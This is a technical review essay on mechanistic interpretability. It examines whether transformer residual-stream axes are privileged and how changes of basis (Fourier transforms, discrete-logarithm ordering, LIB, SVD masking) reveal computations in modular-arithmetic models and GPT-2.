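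The second target was the human brain, measured by fMRI in small volumes of tissue (voxels) in the language areas while people read sentences. A random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, and it lowered the score for all twelve models in both. An analysis that included all the language voxels gave lower correlations, but the native axes again scored higher than random ones. In the first experiment, the native axes scored 0.044, random axes 0.037 and the best rotation 0.057. In the second, the figures were 0.047, 0.036 and 0.067. In both experiments, the native score was about a third of the way from the random score to the best one.

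The targets for content were linguistic properties. Some were labels that distinguish well-formed items from ill-formed ones, and others were ratings of what a word brings to mind.

| Property | Native minus random | Models with a positive gap | Score of the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammar (12 tests) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Category membership, such as caterpillars and insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
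| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The high scores in the last column are weaker evidence against the native axes than they look. A rotation fitted to a label can turn one axis towards whatever direction best predicts the label, much as a probe does. The properties need at most 23 such directions in total, and the narrowest of the twelve models has 768 axes, so one rotation can include them all. De Varda and colleagues confirm that a single rotation fitted to all 16 tasks scores within 0.015 of rotations fitted to each task separately. The tested properties mostly lie along directions other than the native axes, but the native axes could still line up with properties that nobody tested. The comparison between models is harder to dismiss, because it uses every unit of the other model as a target.

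### What a gap of 0.02 supports

If the axes were arbitrary, the native set would be one more random draw and would beat the average rotation about half the time. The probability of it doing so in all twelve pairs, as it did, would be 1 in 4,096 if the pairs were independent. They aren't, because they all include Pythia-160M, but the brain comparisons don't share that model and show the same pattern. It is therefore unlikely that the axes are still arbitrary after training.

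The preference is weak, however. Squaring the average correlations suggests that a unit's best native partner accounts for roughly 7 per cent of its variance and its best random partner for roughly 6 per cent. Two identical models with 768 independent coordinates of equal variance would score 1 in the native axes and only about 0.12 after a random rotation. The real models score far lower in the native axes and higher in random ones. Random axes probably score as high as 0.25 because the models share a few directions with large variance, and almost any axis picks up some of that variance.

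An average gain of 0.021 could also come from very different patterns. Every unit might have a slightly better partner in the native axes than in random ones. Or about 3 per cent of units might have a perfect partner while the rest match no better than chance, because a rise from 0.25 to 1 in 3 per cent of units also adds about 0.02 to the average. A few coordinates would deserve a researcher's close attention in the second case, but no single coordinate would in the first.

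*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* provides some evidence for the second pattern. It tried to match the coordinates of models from separate pretraining runs, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. A one-to-one matching of all the coordinates predicted held-out data worse than a constant would. But between 0.5 and 3.1 per cent of coordinates matched stably across different sets of prompts. Some of these matches were negative, meaning a rise in one model's coordinate corresponded to a fall in the other's. Interventions on these coordinates had the intended effect only when the signs were right. In the smaller Qwen pair, a large intervention had an effect of +0.185 with the fitted signs and −0.010 without them. These models differ from most of those in the axis-matching study, so the similar percentages may be a coincidence.

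De Varda and colleagues also fitted linear readouts that predict each linguistic property from all the units at once. They used kurtosis to measure how unevenly the weights were distributed; it is high when a few units have most of the weight. In every model, the weights were more concentrated in the native axes than after random rotations. The researchers suggest that this concentration could limit interference by letting a network update one function without disturbing others, but they acknowledge that they didn't test this. They also fitted the readouts themselves, and the models are not known to use them.

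The preference for native axes develops mostly during training. In five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, the gap between native and random axes averaged 0.003 before training, which isn't distinguishable from zero, and 0.014 by the end. Most of the increase came after step 30,000 of 143,000. In all but the smallest size, the matching scores themselves, which reflect the models' overall similarity, peaked within the first 2,000 steps, fell, and only partly recovered, while the gap kept slowly growing.

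This timing fits an explanation involving Adam, which de Varda and colleagues offer only as a possibility. Adam scales the updates of the weights through which each MLP neuron writes to each residual coordinate. If a coordinate ends up getting most of its input from a few neurons, it may respond to the same things they do. The neurons have a privileged basis by construction, which is also where Arora and colleagues find sparse circuits, so similar neurons in two models could produce similar residual coordinates. Nobody has yet checked whether the recurring coordinates are the ones that get most of their input from a few recurring neurons.

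The evidence rules out the claim that the stream's native axes are arbitrary, but it gives little support to reading each coordinate as a feature. Earlier work by Khosla and colleagues found native axes much closer to the optimum in image and audio networks and in the sensory areas of the brain. De Varda and colleagues speculate that one axis per property is impractical for language because the same vector has to serve too many purposes.

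### Are separately trained models random rotations of each other?

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a single-author preprint, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It claims that separately trained transformers of the same architecture compute the same function in residual bases that differ by an essentially random rotation. If that were exactly true, no axis would recur across models more often than expected by chance.

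McCann began with a small transformer that checks sequences containing three kinds of bracket. It has two layers, a 64-dimensional stream and 104,448 parameters. At each position it outputs the current bracket's type, the nesting depth and whether the sequence is still valid. Several of its attention heads have roles that a person can name. One attends evenly to the sequence so far and averages opening minus closing brackets, and a later step multiplies this average by the position to get the depth. Another checks whether a closing bracket has an opening bracket of the same kind. A head in the second layer averages earlier errors, so a single mistake marks the rest of the sequence as invalid.

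The MLPs in the same model have no comparable division of labour. Across 220,738 inputs, the first layer's 256 neurons switched on and off in 67,313 different combinations and the second layer's in 145,834. McCann concludes from the size of each neuron's weights that all 256 neurons in each layer are in use, but McCann's own results for the heads show that weight size is a poor guide. Two heads in the second layer have output weights about as large as those of active heads, yet ablating them raises the loss by less than 0.0001. Even so, the model is a clear example of a computation whose steps a researcher can name and locate, although the neurons that carry out part of it remain hard to separate.

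McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one model's residual stream and applied it to that of a model trained from a different seed. McCann measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average. The transferred autoencoder scored below 0 at every internal site of the bracket model, and from the middle layers onward in nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m. McCann then fitted the rotation that best maps one model's activations onto the other's and applied it before the autoencoder. Explained variance rose to between 0.97 and 0.99 in the bracket model and between 0.85 and 0.99 in Pythia.

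These recoveries show that a rotation aligns the large-scale shape of the two sets of activations, but they are weaker evidence about individual features. In the bracket model, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98, so an autoencoder can reconstruct a vector well without its features meaning the same thing. McCann also checked whether each feature was active on the same tokens in both Pythia models. The average correlation was almost zero before the rotation and only 0.25 to 0.44 after it.

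McCann's argument that the rotations are random relies on their distance from the identity matrix I. For a rotation R in d dimensions,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R),

where tr(R), the sum of the diagonal entries, adds up the cosines between each axis and its rotated version. In a random rotation these nearly cancel, so the distance is close to √(2d), which is 32 for Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions. McCann measured an average of 31.99. But a distance of √(2d) shows only that a coordinate in one model doesn't, on average, resemble the coordinate with the same number in the other. Swapping two units gives the matrix [[0, 1], [1, 0]], whose trace is 0 and whose distance from the identity is exactly √(2 × 2), or 2, even though every unit has a perfect counterpart. Any reordering that leaves no unit in place has the same property. And if 15 of Pythia's 512 axes had exact counterparts under other numbers,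 the distance could still be 32.

McCann's second test has a similar problem. The eigenvalues of a rotation lie on the unit circle in the complex plane, and a random rotation spreads them almost evenly. McCann found no detectable difference between the fitted rotations and random ones (p ≈ 1.000). But a reordering that moves all 512 units around a single cycle has 512 equally spaced eigenvalues, so it is also hard to distinguish from a random rotation with this test. Describing both models along a new set of axes S changes a rotation R to S R Sᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues can't show which axes match.

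The only test of the axes themselves looked for the reordering closest to each fitted rotation. The closest reordering was 29.6 away, compared with 32.0 for the identity. McCann attributes the difference to the search, which would find a fairly close reordering for any random matrix, but gives no figure for one. We can estimate it from the largest entry in each row, which averages about 0.135 in a random rotation of 512 dimensions. If the search could use the largest entry in every row, the closest reordering would be about 29.8 away, or about 29.6 if the search could also flip signs. A real search would do slightly worse, because some rows compete for the same column. The fitted rotations therefore seem to be at least as close to a reordering as random ones, and perhaps slightly closer. We would expect them to be slightly closer from de Varda and colleagues' results, but a difference this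 small could also come from details of the search.

The fit itself also makes R look random, because it covers all 512 directions, including those with so little variance that noise largely decides where the fit sends them. One of McCann's findings is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Autoencoders trained separately on different Pythia models had output directions that matched closely in the original coordinates, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. If the models' features really differed by a random rotation, the best match among 4,096 features in 512 dimensions would typically be below 0.2. McCann treats the match as a sign that this popular similarity measure is misleading. It could also mean that the autoencoders started from the same random values and kept some of them, which would make the measure uninformative for a different reason.

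The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. McCann's failed transfers show that the residual axes of separately trained models are mostly unrelated, but a one-to-one comparison of axes finds slightly more agreement than expected by chance. A method that compares only whole rotations could easily miss this excess of 0.02.

Coordinates are much more stable within one training run. McCann fitted a rotation between step 3,000 and step 143,000 of one Pythia run and found that it was a distance of 16.8 from the identity matrix. By the formula above, the average cosine between an axis's earlier and later directions is therefore about 0.72. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* finds that models fine-tuned from the same base keep 96 to 100 per cent of their coordinates in place. A claim about coordinate 17 may therefore hold for a model and later versions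 of it, but not for a new model trained on the same data.

### Computation away from the output directions

The word "axis" has another meaning in this literature. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, uses it for the direction along which the unembedding reads the next token out of the residual stream. That direction can be spread over every native coordinate. Oskin's claim that a transformer computes "off-axis" means that its intermediate results lie in directions that hardly affect the current prediction. This claim holds equally well in every rotated copy of the network.

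Oskin trained nine 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small, five of which became usable. To measure the direction in which each block writes, he passed its output through the final normalisation and the unembedding and took the angle between the result and the model's final logits. For attention blocks, the angle was between 75 and 96 degrees in every layer. For MLP blocks, it stayed near 85 degrees through most of the network and fell to about 55 degrees by the last layer. On average, the model's final prediction became its top choice at layer 9.2 and remained so in later layers.

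Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so these angles alone don't show that the network avoids the output directions for a reason. To test this, Oskin rotated the value vectors in each attention head towards the output directions and compared the increase in loss with that from a random rotation of the same size. The increase was 64 times as large at 10 degrees and 84 times as large at 20 degrees. When he stopped attention from averaging over tokens, so that each token kept its own rotated value, the ratios fell to 1.05 and 1.14.

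Oskin's explanation is that attention averages the values of many tokens, so if those values contained predictions of the next word, each token would receive a blend of predictions meant for other positions. Keeping the values away from the output directions lets attention move information between tokens without disturbing the prediction at each position. This can't directly explain why MLP blocks also write off-axis, because they don't mix tokens. Oskin suggests that they write there because the information they use and add to is already there. The experiment shows that values containing predictions would do harm, but not that this harm drives training away from the output directions, and Oskin calls the explanation an inference.

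He then inserted a fixed rotation halfway through the network before training. These models also had a penalty that pushed the first six layers to 90 degrees from the output and the last six into alignment with it. The dense version of the rotation mixes all 768 coordinates. The pairwise version replaces each pair of neighbouring coordinates (a, b) with (−b, a), so it only reorders axes and flips signs. In the table, effective dimensions are the participation ratio of the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance, averaged over the first seven layers. Unlike the effective number of units, this measure doesn't depend on the choice of axes. LAMBADA measures how often a model correctly predicts the last word of a passage.

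| Training | Usable runs | LAMBADA accuracy | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 9 | 0.266 | 24 |
| Penalty only | 2 of 8 | 0.161 and 0.237 | 4 to 22 |
| Penalty and dense rotation | 7 of 8 | 0.257 | 54 |
| Penalty and pairwise rotation | 9 of 9 | 0.260 | 30 |

The weights can almost absorb the pairwise rotation, because it doesn't mix the axes. When Oskin tried to undo each rotation by rescaling and shifting single coordinates, the error was 0.05 for the pairwise version and 0.34 for the dense one. The models performed about equally well with either rotation, even though the dense one nearly doubled the number of directions in use. The number of directions a computation occupies can therefore vary a good deal without visibly affecting performance.

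Oskin also argues that the pairwise rotation makes training more reliable than ordinary training, but the evidence is thin. All four failures among those 18 runs were in the ordinary group, which would happen about 4 per cent of the time if the two methods were equally reliable. The ordinary failure rate was also unusually high. Oskin cites an earlier study of the same kind of model in which about one run in ten diverged early in training.

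The results show that the network's performance depends little on its particular axes. Across 25 runs with 13 different inserted rotations, accuracy stayed in roughly the same range. Oskin also aligned two ordinary models by their output directions and compared the directions each used for intermediate concepts. These were 89.7 degrees apart on average, compared with 91.4 degrees for random orientations and about 20 degrees for repeated measurements of one model. Within a model, the concept directions turn by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next, so a coordinate does not necessarily keep its meaning.

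In a last experiment, Oskin chose the axes in advance. He drew a random basis for each run and added a training penalty on correlations between the activations' coordinates in that basis, for the first six layers. Seven of eight runs succeeded. The remaining correlations, measured by their total squared size, were 3 to 28 times smaller in the chosen basis than in comparison bases. Accuracy was unchanged, although perplexity rose from 19.1 to 19.5. Uncorrelated coordinates aren't necessarily meaningful, since each can still mix several features. But the experiment shows that training can settle on axes chosen by a researcher with little loss in performance, at least in a model with 125 million parameters.

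## Can new axes gather a spread-out computation?

It is hard to judge whether new axes match a network's real variables when nobody knows what those variables are. Small arithmetic problems make this easier, because the mathematics suggests in advance what a solution could look like. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113, and worked out how it gets its answers. The network's method is short when written in sines and cosines, but hard to see in any one neuron or input.

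### Adding numbers by turning a circle

The network has one layer, a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 512 ReLU neurons and no normalisation. It takes a, b and an equals sign as input and outputs a logit for every possible answer c. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those pairs quickly but began to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay that researchers call grokking.

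The trained network first places each number on a circle. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding maps a to cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point at angle wa, and does the same for b. Adding 113 to a moves the point k full turns around the circle, back to where it started, as arithmetic modulo 113 requires.

The attention and MLP blocks then combine the two angles:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

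sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

This step multiplies functions of a by functions of b, so no linear map can do it. The last step is linear. For each candidate answer c, the values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the output matrices can store, and the logit uses

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc).

This equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c. But with one frequency the margin is tiny, because for any k some wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The network uses five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5, and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, would score about 2.6.

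All of this would be hard to see by looking at single neurons. One neuron follows the frequency k = 42. Since 42 × 35 is one more than a multiple of 113, adding 35 to a turns its point by only 1/113 of a circle, so the neuron responds almost identically to 0, 35, 70 and 105, while 0 and 1 are more than a third of a circle apart. A list of the inputs that activate this neuron most would look random. Every input also uses all five frequencies, and each frequency involves many neurons, including 44 for frequency 14.

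Two changes of axes make the computation compact, and the first applies to the inputs. The network receives each number as a vector of 113 entries, with a 1 in that number's place and zeros elsewhere. One constant, 56 cosine waves and 56 sine waves form another set of 113 axes for this space. They are at right angles to each other, so with suitable scaling the Fourier transform is a rotation. The embedding has a column for each number in the original axes, and all of them are needed, but only six frequencies have an appreciable size in the Fourier axes, and later parts of the network make significant use of five.

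The second change of axes concerns the MLP activations. Let W be the matrix that takes the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. Nanda and colleagues found that

W ≈ Σ_k [cos(w_k c) u_kᵀ + sin(w_k c) v_kᵀ],

where the sum runs over the five frequencies and each u_k and v_k is a direction in the space of neurons. The part of W that this leaves out has under 0.55 per cent of its size. The activations' component along u_k should be a multiple of cos(w_k(a+b)), and along v_k a multiple of sin(w_k(a+b)). These formulas explain between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance. In the logits, too, the trigonometric directions are at right angles, which lets *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) measure the algorithm's contribution by projecting onto them.

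Ablation confirms that these ten directions are both necessary and sufficient for the network's performance. Keeping only the activations' components along them halved the loss, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the other 502 dimensions contribute only a little noise. Removing those components raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

The ten directions describe the MLP's contribution to the output, but the multiplication happens in the neurons. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes are useful for describing that step. In 433 of the 512 neurons, sines and cosines of a single frequency, and products of two of them, explain more than 85 per cent of the variance. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the computation mostly lines up with the neuron axes, in the sense that different frequencies use different neurons. Each neuron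 also contains terms that don't help produce the answer. When the researchers reduced every neuron to its useful terms, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), the loss fell by 77 per cent. The neuron axes already separate the frequencies, so the change of basis gathers the dozens of neurons that share each one.

Not every network that learns to add has such a short description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier results in which one-layer MLPs without attention used half as many frequencies as there are numbers. For 113 numbers, that would be all 56 possible frequencies. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) also notes that models without attention can learn algorithms that don't rely on the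 trigonometric identities. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same identities in an image generator that produces a picture of the sum.

### Multiplication needs the numbers in another order

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes Fourier transforms as specific to modular addition. That is slightly too narrow, because multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime is equivalent to modular addition. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which covers every number except zero. A number's discrete logarithm is the exponent that 3 needs to produce it, so 2 has logarithm 2 and 6 has logarithm 3. Their product is 12, which leaves the remainder 5, and 5 has logarithm 2 + 3 = 5. In general, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 7 adds their logarithms modulo 6.

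In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a transformer of the same design to multiply modulo 113. Nguyen took the Fourier transform of the trained network twice, once with the numbers in their usual order and once with them ordered by their discrete logarithms. The Gini coefficient in the table is 0 when all frequencies have the same size and approaches 1 when one dominates.

| Measure | Usual order | Discrete-logarithm order |
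|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's frequencies | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Effective number of frequencies | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their power at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

Earlier researchers, including Furuta and colleagues, had reported that networks trained on multiplication use all frequencies, which suggested a more complicated method than the one for addition. Nguyen attributes this result to the order of the numbers. A wave that is smooth when the numbers are ordered by their logarithms looks like noise when they are in their usual order, so its Fourier transform has power at every frequency.

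Reordering the inputs is a rotation of the 113-entry input vectors (112 here, since zero has no logarithm), so it changes the axes but doesn't change the network. The task fixes this order before anyone looks at the network, except for the choice of which number to take powers of, and a different choice only renumbers the frequencies. This matters because someone free to choose any order could make almost any list of 112 numbers look smooth. In follow-up experiments, Nguyen found the same pattern for ten primes, and for the prime 113 in about 80 per cent of training runs with different random seeds. The evidence is descriptive, since Nguyen doesn't ablate the four main frequencies to show that the network needs them.

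Each neuron was tuned to a single frequency, so the network only looked diffuse because of the axes chosen for the inputs. A researcher who didn't know about discrete logarithms would have had no obvious reason to try this order.

### Frequencies in the directions of learning

The right axes might also make it simpler to describe how a network learns. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Xu (2026) studied the weight updates of small two-layer transformers during training on arithmetic modulo 97. A few directions in weight space account for much of the variation in 20 successive updates, and Xu calls the boundary between these directions and the rest the spectral edge. These directions describe changes in weights, not activations, and are more informative about training than about the finished circuit.

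Xu tests what a direction does by moving the trained attention weights slightly along it and recording how far the final residual stream moves for each pair (a, b). For addition, Xu averages this response over all pairs with the same sum, takes the Fourier transform, and measures the share of power at the strongest frequency. If the power were spread evenly across frequencies, that share would be about 0.02.

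The response looks diffuse in the network's own coordinates. The changes to the residual stream occupy about 40 of its 128 dimensions. Xu also reports that no attention head stands out, because the largest block of weights holds about 0.14 of a direction's squared length, compared with 0.125 if eight heads shared it equally. This comparison is doubtful because Xu defines a block as one of four matrices in one of the eight heads, so an even spread over the 32 blocks would give only 0.03.

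Grouping the pairs by the right quantity reveals more structure, although the amount depends on the task.

| Task | Pairs grouped by | Strongest frequencies | Highest share at one frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | the sum | 25 and 26 | 0.40 |
| ab | the sum of discrete logarithms | 29 | 0.32 |
| a − b | the difference | 6, 16 and 32 | 0.19 |
| a² + b² | five alternatives | none dominant | 0.10 to 0.15 |

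For addition, at most 40 per cent of the power lies at a single frequency, although Xu describes the computation as collapsing to one. The three leading directions all peak at 25 or 26, and this agreement is more convincing than the size of any one peak. For multiplication, the discrete-logarithm relabelling raises the leading direction's share from 0.054 to 0.32, a 5.9-fold increase. The average increase across the three leading directions is 2.7-fold. As a check, Xu applied the relabelling to addition, where it should reduce the concentration, and the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 of its previous value.

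For a² + b², Xu tried the output itself, its discrete logarithm, two groupings based on a factorisation of the sum of squares, and a two-dimensional transform over both inputs. None worked better on directions at the spectral edge than on directions below it. Since a² + b² = (a + b)² − 2ab, Xu then tested whether the network combines addition with multiplication by predicting the response from Fourier features of both. Including products of the two kinds of feature raised R² from 0.04 to 0.16. Xu takes this as a sign of composition, but the same products raised R² by about 0.1 for addition and multiplication alone, which don't need them, so some of the gain may come from having more features.

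A task with simple algebra doesn't always produce a network that looks simple. Subtraction is just addition with b relabelled as −b, yet its leading directions are no more concentrated than the rest, which Xu reports as a negative result. A network could also compute the sum of squares by putting a² and b² on a circle and adding them there, and Xu's first grouping should have detected this. A task may therefore have good axes that don't suit what a particular network learns in training.

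### Axes calculated from the network itself

English grammar has no known counterpart to a table of discrete logarithms from which to choose the axes, so for language models they have to come from the network itself. The usual first attempt is principal component analysis (PCA), the same rotation onto the directions of greatest variance that SliceGPT uses. But activations can vary a great deal along a direction without affecting any later computation.

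*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method, LIB, that also takes the next layer into account. LIB starts at the last layer, where the axes are the principal components, and works backwards. At each layer it makes two changes.

The first is PCA with a rescaling. LIB subtracts the average activation, rotates onto the principal components, discards those with almost no variance, and divides each of the rest by its standard deviation. The remaining coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. Any further rotation preserves both properties, so LIB can use a different criterion to choose one.

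The second change uses the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of slopes for how much each feature in the next layer changes when each coordinate in this one changes slightly, on input x. LIB averages J(x)ᵀJ(x) over the dataset and takes the eigenvectors of the result as its new axes. These are the singular vectors of all the Jacobians stacked into one tall matrix. Directions that don't affect the next layer have singular value zero, and LIB drops them. It multiplies the others by their singular values, so a feature's size reflects how strongly it affects the next layer.

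Suppose the rescaled coordinates are x₁ and x₂, and the next layer computes

y₁ = 2(x₁ + x₂), y₂ = x₁ − x₂.

Each output depends on both inputs, which makes four connections. The eigenvectors of JᵀJ = [[5, 3], [3, 5]] point along the sum and the difference, the same axes as in the rotation R from the first examples. With z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and z₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, the layer becomes y₁ = 2√2 z₁ and y₂ = √2 z₂, which has only two connections.

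This works for any linear layer unless some of its singular values are equal. If x has uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, then y = Jx has covariance JJᵀ. LIB has already made the next layer's features uncorrelated, so JJᵀ is diagonal and the rows of J are at right angles. Using those rows as axes gives every feature in y a single connection. The algebra guarantees this result, so it gives no information about the network. When a layer is nonlinear, J changes from one input to the next, and generally no single rotation can simplify every version of it. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved their choice gives the fewest connections in that case.

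They then draw an interaction graph, with the features of each layer as nodes and the strengths of their effects as edges. For feature j in one layer and feature i in the next, the effect on input x is

A_ij(x) = f_j(x) ∫₀¹ ∂F_i/∂z_j dα, with the slope taken at z = αf(x).

Here f(x) is the vector of features and F is the layer that turns it into the next vector of features. The formula scales all the features up together from zero to their actual values and adds up the part of the change in feature i that comes through feature j. An edge's weight is the root mean square of these effects over the dataset, because positive and negative effects would cancel in a plain average. To measure how sparse the graph is, the researchers remove edges, weakest first, until the network's performance drops below a chosen level.

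### What LIB finds in small networks

Modular addition provides a test with a known answer, since good features should each follow one frequency. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five networks from different random seeds. They took the ten most important features in each layer and counted those with over 90 per cent of their variance in one Fourier term. LIB found 14, 13, 18, 16 and 13 in the five networks, and PCA found 16, 13, 18, 16 and 5. PCA did at least as well as LIB in every network but the last. One reason may be that waves of different frequency are uncorrelated over the full set of numbers, and PCA finds uncorrelated directions.

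LIB was better than PCA at leaving out what the network doesn't use. Between the attention and MLP blocks, Bushnaq and colleagues counted 14 features in the PCA graphs of the five networks that seemed to have no effect on later layers, but only 3 in the LIB graphs. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA to keep accuracy above 99.9 per cent across the attention block in every network, but across the MLP block in only three of the five. An algorithm that groups closely connected nodes only sometimes separated the frequencies into modules. The clearest graph came from a network that the researchers say they picked for its simplicity.

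The gains were more consistent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and classified 47 to 48 per cent of the images correctly, so they had probably learned little beyond colour and brightness. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in every layer of all five networks. Two layers of 60 units have 3,600 possible edges, but about 25 between each pair of layers were enough to stay within 0.1 percentage points of the original accuracy.

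LIB also found one direction in each layer that separates animals from vehicles, where PCA spread the distinction over several. The last of these directions correctly ranks a randomly drawn animal and vehicle 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 94.6 per cent for the network's full output. The animal or vehicle label explains only 54 per cent of the direction's variance. To check whether the rest mattered, the researchers set the direction's value on each image to its average for the correct category, and overall accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. The gain isn't surprising, because the intervention gives the network part of the answer, but it shows that later layers use this direction to tell the two categories apart and that the remaining variance is probably mostly noise.

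### Why LIB stalls on language models

In GPT-2 small, a token's position in the text explains about 97 per cent of the variance in the first four LIB directions. Bushnaq and colleagues couldn't interpret most of the other directions they examined. One responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but neither description predicted which examples would activate it moderately. The PCA directions were about as hard to interpret, so the second rotation hadn't made the directions easier to understand.

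The graph wasn't sparse enough to help either. With either basis, the researchers could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the edges across a block before the loss rose by 0.1, and LIB's advantage was small and noisy. With 768 features on each side, the remaining 5 to 20 per cent would still be about 30,000 to 120,000 edges. The connections at the normalisation steps were nearly all one-to-one, but that is expected mathematically because those steps are close to linear once the scale factor is set aside. The dense connections were in the attention and MLP blocks, where the network does its nonlinear computation.

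Results were somewhat better on TinyStories-1M, a model with a million parameters and a 64-dimensional residual stream that generates children's stories. LIB gave sparser graphs than PCA throughout its attention and MLP blocks. The researchers can't tell whether this was because the model is smaller or because they calculated its second rotation from 50,000 sequences, compared with 500 for GPT-2 small. They didn't repeat the GPT-2 calculation with more data, because even removing 90 per cent of edges instead of 80 would have left the graph too dense for their purposes.

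The LIB paper attributes the failure to the method's assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions, which wouldn't hold if language models use superposition. The failure fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model could have few enough features and still combine them densely, or the average Jacobian could be a poor guide to the axes that matter on particular inputs.

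### Splitting each matrix into singular directions

Instead of looking for one basis for a whole layer, a researcher can split each weight matrix separately. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple maps:

M = Σ_i σ_i w_i r_iᵀ.

Each term reads the input's component along r_i, multiplies it by the singular value σ_i, and writes the result along w_i. The reading directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the writing directions. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, apply this decomposition to GPT-2 small and ask how few terms a behaviour needs.

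They split four kinds of matrix. The query and key matrices of a head combine into one matrix that determines how much one token attends to another, and the value and output matrices combine into one that determines what the head copies. A head's channel is 64 dimensions wide, so the first matrix has 64 terms, and the second has 65 because the researchers fold in the biases. In the MLP block, a nonlinearity separates the input and output matrices, so they split each one separately. Splitting them limits what the neurons can together read from the residual stream and write to it, but doesn't reduce the number of neurons at work.

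Each term gets a mask value m_i between 0 and 1, which multiplies its σ_i. The original weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise

KL(p ‖ p_m) + λ Σ_i m_i.

The first part measures how far the masked model's predictions p_m are from the original predictions p, and is zero when they are identical. The second part penalises every term that stays in use, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. In the copying and MLP matrices, whatever the mask removes is replaced with its value from a run on a slightly altered prompt with a different answer. This keeps the activations close to normal while removing the information the task needs.

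Ahmad and colleagues tested three tasks: choosing the right name, which Wang and colleagues also studied; choosing "he" or "she" to match a name; and continuing a phrase with a later year than the one it mentions.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right name | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Gender pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |
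| Later year | 4.8% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |

The pronoun result is strong, since about 3 per cent of the directions preserve nearly all of the accuracy. On the name task, accuracy falls by nine percentage points. Ahmad and colleagues describe the effect on performance as minimal for the later-year task too, but that is hard to reconcile with an exact match of 0.33. Exact match appears to measure how often the masked model makes the same top prediction as the original. Many years are correct on this task, so a small shift in probability could change the top prediction without making it wrong. The moderate divergence of 0.23 is consistent with this explanation, but without an accuracy figure we can't tell whether the masked model's predictions are still correct.

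These percentages are also shares of a large total. GPT-2 small has 144 heads with 129 terms each and 12 MLP blocks with about 1,537 each, or about 37,000 terms in all. If every term counts equally, 8.7 per cent is about 3,200 terms. The 26 complete heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit contain about 3,350. The two circuits aren't directly comparable, because the masks also cover the MLP blocks, but splitting the heads hasn't made the description much shorter.

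It does give a closer view of what individual heads do. Ahmad and colleagues examined head 6 in layer 9, which belongs to the known circuit for names. Along the seventh direction of its attention matrix, names score +3.5 on average and action words such as "went" score −4.4. Names also score high along the 28th direction, usually higher at the first mention than at later ones. The first direction, which has the largest singular value, responds mainly to the first token of any text and behaves similarly in other heads. So the largest terms aren't necessarily the ones a task depends on, and they report that their learned masks reproduce the model's predictions better than keeping the largest terms.

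### Units of computation or a convenient frame?

Singular directions have one clear advantage over the native coordinates inside a head, because they meet the requirement that a description shouldn't change when the network's function doesn't. Any invertible change of basis between the head's value and output matrices leaves their product the same, and the singular directions depend only on that product, so they stay the same too. Rotating the whole residual stream rotates the singular directions with it.

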